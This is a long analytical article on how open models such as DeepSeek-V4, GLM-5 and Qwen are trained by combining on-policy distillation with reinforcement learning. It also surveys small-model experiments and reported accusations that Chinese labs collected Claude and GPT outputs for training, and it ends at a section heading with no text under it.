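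DeepSeek used more than ten such teachers for V4. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the student minimises a weighted sum:

loss = w₁ × KL(student ‖ teacher 1) + w₂ × KL(student ‖ teacher 2) + …

The weights reflect each teacher's importance, and DeepSeek intends the student to learn from the teacher that suits the task, such as the coding specialist for programming.

DeepSeek also changed how it computes the divergence. In the "copy" and "replace" example, the method that needs less compute gives +1.10, −0.85 or 0 depending on which token the student writes, and these values average −0.37 over many attempts. DeepSeek found that such noisy estimates often made training unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary and gets the 0.37 directly. With a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing the probabilities for one attempt a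 million tokens long would take over 200 gigabytes. DeepSeek instead stores the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

Others compromise to save computation. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes training a student with four teachers, keeping separate probabilities for only the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each point and combining the rest. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 and the coding model KAT-Coder-V2 among models built along similar lines. According to Hugging Face, the teachers in such schemes are usually no larger than the student and built from the same base model, but they teach well because each has specialised.

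Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 combines distillation and RL within a single update. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) gives the rule as

advantage = distillation advantage + α × outcome advantage

where the outcome advantage comes from the reward for the whole attempt and α sets its weight. Suppose the student writes "replace", for which the teacher gives −0.85, but the attempt succeeds and earns an outcome advantage of 1. With α = 1, the token's advantage is +0.15, so the student becomes more likely to write a word that the teacher advised against. The outcome reward lets the student become better than its teachers. Asking whether this update is distillation or RL has no useful answer, although a developer could test how much each term contributes by running the training without it.

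Whether to call even plain on-policy distillation "distillation" or "RL" is partly a matter of taste. Xiaomi describes its multi-teacher stage as an RL process, and Thinking Machines says the method can be added to some RL programs by changing one line of code. In an extreme case, the teacher and student are the same model. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gives its Composer 2.5 model a hint about the desired behaviour and uses that version to teach the model without the hint.

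### What the three most detailed recipes disclose

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V4 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute | Over 10% of pretraining cost | No figure with the training stages | No figure with the training stages |
| Agent tasks | About 85,000 tasks, some of them in 1,827 synthetic environments | Capacity for hundreds of thousands of simultaneous sandboxes | Over 10,000 software environments, thousands for the terminal |
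| Agent scores before and after RL | In a chart, for RL on synthetic tasks | None with the training stages | None with the training stages |
| Cold-start data | Own model prompted to combine reasoning and tool use; older examples unattributed | "High-quality, domain-specific data" | Trajectories from executable environments, improved by RL experts; first source unnamed |
| Final stage | RL on mixed tasks | Distillation from over ten specialists | Distillation from earlier stages |

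Comparing the scores of successive models doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. DeepSeek rose from 73.1 per cent with V3.2 to 80.6 with V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, and from 46.4 to 67.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In DeepSeek's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 80.8 and 65.4. V4 Pro's training included a new distillation stage, but DeepSeek also more than doubled the size of the base model and lengthened its context from 128,000 tokens to a million.

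Comparing V4 Pro with the smaller V4 Flash gives some idea of how much the base model matters, because DeepSeek describes one post-training recipe for both. Flash has 284 billion parameters and Pro has 1.6 trillion. Flash scores only 1.6 points below Pro on SWE-bench Verified, but 11 points below it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If the two did get equivalent post-training, Pro's stronger base model accounts for most of those 11 points.

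Some gains come from how the model is run and need no training. V3.2 scores 51.4 per cent on the search test BrowseComp, but 67.6 per cent when the scaffold deletes the history of tool calls whenever the context fills up. GLM-5 rises from 55.3 to 62.0 per cent on the same test when the scaffold keeps only the five most recent tool results. V3.2's gain of 16 points is larger than the gain from RL on AIME in Qwen's comparison. A developer that reported only the higher score could make its training look more effective than it was.

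### Where a closed model can still enter

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for each token the student writes. The APIs of closed models generally don't return token probabilities, and an API that returned them only for its own answers would not be enough. DeepSeek's version also uses the output of the teacher's last internal layer, which requires access to the teacher's weights. Developers therefore mostly use their own models as teachers in these stages, or open models from someone else, as Thinking Machines did with Qwen.

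Lambert also thinks Chinese labs could not afford to use the strongest closed models as teachers during RL. The barrier may not be complete, since *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a proposed "black-box" form of on-policy distillation. None of the recipes above describes using such a method with a closed teacher.

As in GLM-4.5, a skill learned through RL can reach the released model by distillation. For example, RL might teach a coding specialist to run the tests before it edits anything, and merging might then pass this habit on to the student. The habit would have come from RL on the developer's own tasks, even though the last training stage was pure distillation.

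The specialist could instead have picked up the same habit in its cold start, from trajectories that Claude had written. RL would again make the habit more frequent, and merging would pass it on. The scores before and after merging could be identical in the two cases. To tell the two cases apart, DeepSeek or Xiaomi would have to retrain the specialists from a cold start without Claude's trajectories and then repeat the merging, which would be very expensive with more than ten specialists.

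Lambert thinks rivals' outputs matter mainly in supervised fine-tuning and mid-training, and that merging with several teachers makes their effect on the final model harder to determine. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that a little external data at the start of a specialist's training matters most when the starting model is weak. By 2026, these developers were starting from strong models.

The GLM-5 report describes another way closed models influenced RL. For mathematics and science, Z.ai looked for problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that "stronger teacher models", such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. Z.ai describes using these teachers here only to choose problems. GLM-5 still had to find its own solutions, and separate judges provided its rewards.

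The choice of problems still matters, because the model learns nothing from RL on a problem if every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, Z.ai's 32 attempts have about a 28 per cent chance of including at least one success, compared with 8 per cent for eight attempts. Z.ai could have found many such problems without GPT-5.2 by running its own model many more times, as DeepSeek did with its 100 attempts per task. That would have taken more compute and missed sound problems that the model never solved. The closed models probably saved Z.ai some compute and improved its set of problems, but Z.ai reports no run without them.

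## Experiments that train the same model by imitation and by reinforcement learning

Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published the four scores that would separate the effects of imitation and RL in their large models, but several research groups have published them for small models. These groups train copies of one starting model by imitation, by RL and by both, then run the same tests on every copy. The earliest comparisons used mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check immediately.

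### R1-Zero and the students of R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the 671-billion-parameter base model of DeepSeek V3 by RL alone, without a cold start (initial fine-tuning on example answers). The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question during training, and fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

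R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek began training its main model, R1, with thousands of cold-start examples and alternated RL with SFT. It then used R1 as a teacher for smaller models, including a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and also trained a Qwen model of that size by RL. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the models distilled from R1 did better than small models trained with the same RL.

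In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with far less data. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 answer each one once, and trained Qwen2.5-32B on the answers, including the roughly 15 per cent that were wrong. They compared the resulting model with three that other groups had trained from the same base by RL alone.

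| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.8% | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| Imitation of R1 | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| RL (DAPO) | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% | 48.7% |
| RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% | 57.7% |
| RL (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 8,000 | 27.3% | 10.2% | 48.4% |

The imitation run took under three hours on 16 GPUs. RL runs of this kind typically take more than 48 hours on more than 64 GPUs, which is over 60 times as many GPU-hours. But that count leaves out the teacher's own RL, so the experiment compares a small RL run with imitation of a model trained by a very large one.

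The baseline is also uncertain, because the untrained Qwen model scored 16.8 per cent on AIME 2024 with one prompt format and 4.7 per cent with another. The three RL models differ in their data and settings, and their scores range from 27.3 to 50.6 per cent, so the results depend heavily on how a group runs RL.

Hu and colleagues traced part of the student's advantage to the expressions of doubt in R1's reasoning. The student often wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively" before changing its approach, and the RL models almost never did. When the researchers blocked these words, the student's AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2 to 50.3 per cent, and it sometimes wrote similar expressions in Chinese instead. R1-Zero, however, learned to write "wait" through RL alone. A larger base model may learn useful behaviour during RL that a 32-billion-parameter model doesn't, so experiments on small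 models may understate what RL can do.

### Solving a problem once in many attempts

Most of the scores above are pass@1 scores, which give the chance that a model solves a problem in a single attempt, averaged over the test. Pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts. If p is its chance on one problem,

pass@k = average over all problems of [1 − (1 − p)^k]

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems in a single attempt, and pass@k with a large k measures what share of problems it can solve given many attempts. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, show that the two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model solves two problems 90 per cent of the time and a third 0.3 per cent of the time, while another solves all three half the time. The first model has the higher pass@1, at 60 per cent against 50.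 With 256 attempts per problem, however, the first model reaches about 85 per cent and the second almost 100.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with one version trained by RL and another trained on R1's outputs. It concluded that RL did not extend the range of problems the base model could solve given enough attempts, while imitating R1 did.

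Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. RL raised its pass@1 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 60.6 to 74.2 per cent, but its pass@256 barely changed, from 97.2 to 97.0 per cent. The base model had solved 18 of the problems in only one to four of 256 attempts. After RL, 11 were still in that range and 3 were never solved. During RL, a model learns nothing from a hard problem while every attempt fails, and updates from easier problems can make correct solutions to hard ones even rarer. However, the base model's pass@256 was already so high that this test could hardly have shown RL expanding the range of problems the model can solve.

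To test imitation, Kim and colleagues used the harder AIME 2025, where DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 had a pass@256 of 70.0 per cent and its base model 56.7, a difference of four problems out of 30. They then trained another student on a stronger Qwen model's answers, using only problems that the base model could already sometimes solve. Its pass@1 on MATH500 rose from 60 to 68 per cent, but its range did not widen. They conclude that imitation widens the range only if it brings new knowledge. The amount of data may also have mattered, because DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, whereas Kim and colleagues used at most 30,000.

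If the pattern also holds for agents, it helps explain why a cold start can make RL more effective. But these experiments all use math problems, where the model never has to react to a failing test or an unexpected web page.

### The four scores on agent tasks

In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to repair software and work on the command line. For imitation they used about 10,000 trajectories from a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-4.7. For RL they used about 5,000 tasks and rewarded the model for passing all of a task's tests. The main RL run took 46 hours on 24 GPUs. They averaged the scores on three benchmarks: a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and OpenThoughts-TBLite, a set of 100 terminal tasks designed as a faster substitute for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

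Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues studied agents that click and type in a browser in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025). The student model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the teacher was Llama 3.3 70B. The benchmarks were MiniWoB++, with 30 short tasks of two to five steps, and WorkArena, with 33 office tasks of three to ten steps. The researchers tried 1,370 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, because RL results depend heavily on them.

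The table also includes Hou and colleagues' two Qwen models, whose teacher was also a Qwen model. The last two columns give imitation's share of the total gain when imitation is counted before RL and after RL, respectively.

| Student and test | Start | RL alone | Imitation alone | Both | Share, imitation first | Share, imitation last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench Verified (Hou and colleagues) | 11.2 | 15.9 | 21.5 | 24.4 | 78% | 64% |
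| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified (Hou and colleagues) | 53.2 | 58.4 | 57.9 | 59.9 | 70% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, three agent tests (Raoof and colleagues) | 2.7 | 3.6 | 15.1 | 21.7 | 65% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MiniWoB++ (Vattikonda and colleagues) | 29.5 | 43.5 | 55.2 | 67.2 | 68% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WorkArena (Vattikonda and colleagues) | 8.3 | 8.0 | 28.4 | 35.4 | 74% | 101% |

(The last share exceeds 100 per cent because RL alone slightly lowered the score.)

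Averaged over the two orders, imitation accounts for between 66 and 88 per cent of the gain in the students that started below 30 per cent. For Qwen3.5-9B, which already solved half its tasks, the figure is 46 per cent, but this is much less certain because the model gained only 6.7 points in total. Singhal and colleagues put the variation between runs of one of their models at about 1 point on SWE-bench Verified. A 1-point change in Qwen3.5-9B's final score would move the 22 per cent to as low as 9 or as high as 32.

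Imitation in these experiments means copying an open model. The shares show how much a student of this size can gain from a better model's trajectories, whether that model is open or closed, but they don't estimate how much closed models contributed.

On the web benchmarks, imitation alone left Llama 3.1 8B about 8 points below its teacher on both MiniWoB++ and WorkArena. Adding RL took it past the teacher on MiniWoB++, by 67.2 to 63.2, and almost level with it on WorkArena. The gain from RL carried over poorly to WorkArena tasks absent from training. On those tasks, the student scored 28.8 per cent with both methods and 26.4 with imitation alone, while the teacher scored 44.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 70.0.

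### What moves the shares

In Raoof and colleagues' experiments, the gain from RL depended on which tasks the model practised. They ran RL separately on eight sets of tasks, each time starting from the same imitation-trained model, which scored 15.1. The best set raised the score to 21.7 and the next best to 17.4. The other six left it within about a point of 15.1, while repeated runs differ by about 2 points, so testing any one of those six alone would have suggested that RL added nothing.

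The best training set consisted of competition-style puzzles, each solved by writing a single Python function, with no repositories to repair. RL on these puzzles taught the model to replace long exploration with a short routine of looking, editing and submitting, which also helped on SWE-bench.

The scaffold also affects each method's share of the gain. In Terminus-2, the scaffold used for this comparison, the untrained Qwen3-8B solved 5.3 per cent of the SWE-bench sample. Its best result across several scaffolds was 13.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the gain from imitation therefore probably came from becoming familiar with Terminus-2. Unfamiliarity with the scaffold may also explain why RL alone failed, since a model that can't use its tools rarely earns a reward. RL alone added 4.7 points to Hou and colleagues' Qwen3-8B, which had already learned the tool formats.

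More imitation can replace some RL. Across seven agent benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 27.9 per cent after training on the 10,000 trajectories and with RL, and 27.4 per cent after training on 100,000 trajectories without RL. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored higher with the larger dataset and no RL, at 38.9 per cent compared with 31.9.

In the web study, Llama 3.1 8B reached its best imitation-only score on MiniWoB++ after about 11 exaFLOPs of computing (one exaFLOP is 10^18 operations), including what the teacher used to write the trajectories. Vattikonda and colleagues matched that score with about 6 exaFLOPs by switching to RL partway through. Switching immediately worked less well. Raoof and colleagues likewise found that RL helped most after a moderate amount of SFT.

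The quality of the demonstrations also matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compared cold starts on complete tool-using trajectories with those on synthetic trajectories, made by stitching tool calls into existing text. The complete trajectories worked better because the stitched ones leave out how a model decides when to call a tool and what to do with the result. A developer with poor cold-start data could therefore get less from the same RL system.

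At 32 billion parameters, the four scores have to be pieced together from different papers. Qwen3-32B solved 29.1 per cent of SWE-bench Verified in Raoof and colleagues' tests. Song and colleagues list 39.4 per cent for a version that another group trained by RL alone and 54.6 for one trained by SFT and RL. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists 52.6 for SWE-Lego's version, trained by SFT alone. Imitation alone again scores higher than RL alone, but the groups used different data and, in some cases, different scaffolds.

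### Replacing the teacher with the student's own attempts

A developer that lost access to a rival's outputs could train on its own model's successful attempts instead. Two of the studies tested something close to this.

Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct answers, using up to eight per problem. Its MATH500 score rose by only 0.8 points, from 62.6 to 63.4. Training on a stronger Qwen model's answers, also limited to problems the base model could already solve, raised the score by about 8 points. The base model learned something from the stronger model's way of reasoning that its own correct answers didn't contain.

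The base model reached 74.2 per cent after training on answers from its RL-trained sibling, which scored 74.8. In this case, imitation transferred nearly everything the sibling had learned through RL. Z.ai relied on the same effect when it merged its specialist models into GLM-4.5.

In the web study, Vattikonda and colleagues repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own successful attempts, a simpler method than standard RL, which was less stable for this model. On MiniWoB++, its score rose from 32.8 to 52.5 per cent, most of the way to the 57.0 it reached by imitating a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. On WorkArena, training on its own successes brought no improvement (5.2 per cent before, 4.5 after), while imitation raised its score to 25.0.

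The more often a model already succeeds, therefore, the less it needs a teacher. A large open model solves most SWE-bench tasks, so it could collect its own successful attempts to train on. On a new and much harder kind of task, it might succeed too rarely to do that, like the small Qwen model on WorkArena.

### Why the strongest model is often not the best teacher

Raoof and colleagues had five models attempt the same mix of tasks, trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories from each, and compared the resulting models.

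| Teacher | SWE-bench sample | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3% | 8.2% | 18.6% |
| GLM-5 | 33.0% | 7.5% | 18.3% |
| GLM-4.7, compressed | 28.0% | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| GLM-4.6, compressed | 26.0% | 6.4% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 3.8% | 11.9% |

GPT-5.3-Codex, the only closed teacher, was the best of the five at these tests, but its student was the weakest on every test. The top three teachers are too close to rank. Raoof and colleagues do not explain why GPT-5.3-Codex produced the weakest student, but other experiments suggest two reasons.

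One possible explanation is that the Codex trajectories may have lacked the reasoning that closed models often hide. The student could then learn from the teacher's actions but not from the reasoning behind them. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the student's score depended partly on the expressions of doubt and changes of plan in R1's visible reasoning.

An expert's solution can also be too short to learn from. On a bug like the one in xarray, a very strong model might open the right file at once and change two lines. A weak student can copy those steps, but it lacks the knowledge the teacher used to find the file. A teacher that searches, reproduces the fault and tries again shows a procedure that also works on bugs the student doesn't recognise. Raoof and colleagues got a better student by dropping trajectories of fewer than five turns than by using either of the two other filters they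 tried. The advantage remained when they trained each student on the same number of tokens.

In *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026), the guidance for the comparison methods came from DeepSeek V3, which scored lower on SWE-bench Verified than the model being trained. This limits how much of the gain could come from copying a stronger coding model. However, DeepSeek V3 had access to the correct answers, which the model being trained did not.

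Some large training recipes already use open teachers. Singhal and colleagues tested NVIDIA's models after SFT on about 430,000 trajectories, most from GLM-5.2. If open teachers work as well as closed ones, losing access to Claude or GPT would matter less to a developer. But the ranking comes from one small student and one closed model. A student with hundreds of billions of parameters might be able to follow the expert's shortcuts, and the GLM and Kimi teachers may themselves have learned from closed models.

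### RL on models that are already capable

Experiments that start from a stronger model are closer to what open developers do, but they rarely include an imitation-only version for comparison. *SWE-Universe* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, reports RL on the company's own Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers removed tasks that the model found too easy or too hard, then let it take up to 200 turns per attempt. Its score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, rose from about 32 per cent to a peak of 42.0. Alibaba has an interest in showing that its training environments work, and the peak is the most favourable point on a training curve. The same method contributed to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but that final score doesn't show how much RL added.

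*SWE-TRACE* lists a version of Qwen3-Coder-30B with further RL at 62.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, while Nebius gives about 50 per cent for Qwen's own model of that size. Some of the 12-point difference may come from the different scaffold, but the two results suggest that RL can still add around ten points to a model its developer has already trained for coding. RL after SFT added less to Song and colleagues' models, raising the 4-billion-parameter one by 5.8 points, from 27.6 to 33.4 per cent, and the larger one by 3.6 points.

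*SWE-growth* (2026) separates the methods better. It trains Qwen3-Coder-30B in one scaffold by self-play RL without a teacher, by imitation of a teacher on 6,805 tasks, and by SFT followed by RL. The methods still overlap, however. In the SFT data for the combined method, the student wrote the actions that solved the task, while GPT-5.1 supplied the examples of how to manage memory. Alibaba had also trained the starting model to act as a coding agent before releasing it.

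### From eight billion parameters to a trillion

Most of the student models in the agent experiments above have 7 to 9 billion parameters, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion. The RL budgets differ even more. Raoof and colleagues' main run used about 1,100 GPU-hours, whereas DeepSeek used more than a tenth as much compute for post-training V3.2 as for pretraining it. Imitation has the greatest advantage when a small model gets little RL, because the model seldom earns a reward and has a lot to learn from a teacher. The results for R1-Zero and Qwen3.5-9B suggest that RL alone achieves more when the starting model is better.

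How much a model can gain by imitation also depends on how far it starts behind its teacher. Llama 3.1 8B began 34 points below its teacher on MiniWoB++. A leading open model trails the best closed models by much less on many tests, so it has less to gain by copying them. The gap can still be large on the hardest tasks, such as turning browser flaws into working attacks.

The starting models may also have been trained on other models' outputs. Raoof and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already post-trained, and even base models learn from web text that includes chatbot output. "RL alone" in these experiments means RL without further imitation. If earlier imitation made the starting model better at using tools, some of the gain credited to RL depends on that imitation.

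For the largest open models, most of the two-by-two comparison is still empty:

| | No imitation | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | Base models tested on knowledge, mathematics and code, not as agents | DeepSeek-V3.2 after SFT, in a chart, with its own RL-trained specialists as teachers |
| RL | R1-Zero, for mathematics and other problems with checkable answers; nothing for long agent tasks | Final scores of all the released models |

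The most valuable missing number is the agent score of a large model trained by RL alone. Without it, an analyst who had the other three scores could calculate how much imitation improves the starting model, but not how much it adds to RL. For Qwen3.5-9B, the most capable student with all four scores, imitation's share of the total gain is 70 per cent by the first measure and 22 per cent by the second.

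## Signs that open models were trained on closed models' outputs

In the small-model experiments, the researchers named the teacher models. For Kimi, GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek, most of the evidence about closed teachers comes from the closed models' owners. These companies can see the requests sent to their servers, but usually not what a rival does with the answers. Outsiders can't see the requests, though they can examine the released models for traces of Claude or ChatGPT.

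### The first counts, in February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the first detailed counts. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers, which it said had broken its terms of service.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, using and coordinating tools |
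| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, rewording answers on politically sensitive subjects |

MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted the skills that agentic benchmarks test. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that saw the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

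This is good evidence that people at the three companies used Claude heavily, though outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of its own logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The purpose of the requests is less certain, because developers also run rivals' models on benchmarks, which takes many requests. One pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at 100 steps per task, would take 50,000 requests, so three passes would match DeepSeek's total if each step counts as an exchange. But Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for written-out reasoning and for grades, which are useful for training and which benchmarking doesn't explain.

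In the same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. OpenAI had first accused DeepSeek in January 2025, soon after R1 appeared.

### Larger counts and the replies

The U.S. government then took up the accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a White House memo from April 2026 that made the accusation in its title. TechRadar described a State Department cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, so the cable may repeat Anthropic's findings rather than independently confirm them.

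NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September, adds Alibaba, Z.ai and StepFun to the list of accused companies, and GPT, Gemini and Grok to the list of models they allegedly used. It says DeepSeek used US models' outputs to train V3 and R1, which would mean the practice began before the agentic era. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Moonshot has used US models for both SFT and RL since at least mid-2025, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. The agencies may have relied partly on information from the American companies, so their advisory may not be independent evidence either.

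Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, gives new counts for five developers. The counts cover periods of different lengths, so the table also shows a daily average.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
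| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times its February figure, so its small share of the first disclosure no longer shows that it made little use of Claude. But a short period may include a burst of activity, so the daily averages don't show what a company did over a whole year. The split between companies is also less certain than the combined total, because some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

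Most of these exchanges came too late to explain the results open models had already achieved. DeepSeek released V4 and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April, before the periods in which Anthropic counted their requests. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June. The September counts are more relevant to later models, such as GLM-5.3. The February counts and the agencies' claims about 2024 and 2025 are more relevant to the models released by April.

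The accused companies have said little. None of the six named in the advisory answered The Next Web, according to its article *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Their silence is weak evidence either way, because a company facing possible sanctions has reason to say nothing even if an accusation is false.

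Chinese officials have replied more often. An embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and the commerce ministry denied its allegations. But at a July meeting with US officials in Chengdu, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to a US official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Their defence concerns the practice in general and is neither an admission nor a denial of what any particular company did.

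Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He argued that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back competitors. The accusations could be accurate even if he is right on both points. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

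Z.ai has acknowledged using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to help choose RL problems for GLM-5. This is a much narrower use than the one Anthropic describes, but it leaves only the extent and kind of use in dispute.

### From exchanges to training data

Interconnects made a rough conversion from exchanges to tokens. If an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the 16.4 million exchanges of MiniMax and Moonshot come to

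16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

The two companies' exchanges would be 8 to 20 times as large as the supervised fine-tuning dataset of Olmo 3, an American open model, which had 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, compared with about 4 billion for the 800,000 examples it used to train the models it distilled from R1, assuming 5,000 tokens per example.

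The same assumption gives 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. That is between a fifth and a half of all the pretraining data for Qwen3-Coder. Alibaba is unlikely to have trained on that much new text from Claude, so either the exchanges were shorter than assumed or Alibaba did not train on a large part of them.

Agent work could explain much of the difference. An agent's program usually sends the whole history of a task with each request, so the same text passes through the model many times. Suppose a repair takes 100 steps and each step adds 500 tokens. The finished trajectory is 50,000 tokens long, but the 100 requests contain about 2.5 million tokens between them, an average of 25,000 each. Anthropic does not say whether it counts each step as an exchange. If it does, and every exchange came from a task like this one, then the 16.4 million exchanges would amount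 to

16.4 million ÷ 100 = 164,000 trajectories

164,000 × 50,000 = 8.2 billion tokens of distinct text

This is one-fiftieth of the higher estimate. If half the attempts failed their tests and the developer discarded them, about 82,000 trajectories would remain. That is eight times as many as Raoof and colleagues used for the imitation stage of their main experiment, but about a fifth of the number in NVIDIA's SFT set.

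Labs that distil closed models can lose usable data in other ways too. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of certain exchanges, so it may not have kept them all. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning before showing it, which makes it less useful to imitate. The US agencies advise closed developers to also alter their answers to suspected distillers, so some of the data a lab collects in future may be deliberately poor.

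But the counts can also be too low. They leave out GPT, Gemini and Grok, as well as exchanges that a lab bought. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have acquired logs of conversations from legitimate accounts. These conversations look like ordinary customer use to the closed developer. A lab can also use one answer many times. According to The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the attraction for developers short of compute, who could have an American model answer a hard question once and keep the answer to train their own systems.

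### Claude as grader, cleaner and programmer

The token estimate also treats every exchange as an answer to imitate. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Z.ai, but says that most of them cleaned up text that Z.ai had already collected. Counting the original answer and its cleaned version as two examples would count the same solution twice.

Grading is even less like imitation. If DeepSeek's model writes a 10,000-token solution and Claude scores it from 1 to 10, nearly all the text is DeepSeek's. Claude contributes one of ten possible scores, which is at most about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10).

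Many such scores together can still shape a model during RL, and some of DeepSeek's February requests used Claude as a grader. In Interconnects' view, DeepSeek was experimenting with rubrics and was extremely unlikely to have used Claude inside a live RL run, because the requests came through so many scattered accounts. DeepSeek could instead have collected Claude's grades and trained its own grader on them. RL would then use a DeepSeek grader that imitates Claude's judgement.

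Closed models can contribute to RL in ways that have little to do with grades. The February disclosure says that labs also used Claude to create tens of thousands of tasks for RL. Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct the software environments in which its users had been working, and used the resulting data for both SFT and RL. Alibaba used Claude to help build its RL environments. Qwen's training in those environments might include no text written by Claude except the environments' code, and Qwen would learn from its own attempts. Crediting all of Qwen's RL gains to Alibaba's own work would omit Claude's part, but calling those gains distillation would also be wrong, because Claude was doing a programmer's work.

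How much Anthropic can know also depends on how each lab used Claude. SenseTime used it to write its distillation pipeline and to start and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could observe the training itself. That is stronger evidence than any count of exchanges, because a request for a solution doesn't show what the lab did with it. For Alibaba, Anthropic says that Claude's reasoning went into the SFT data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't say how much of that data it made up.

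### Open models that call themselves Claude

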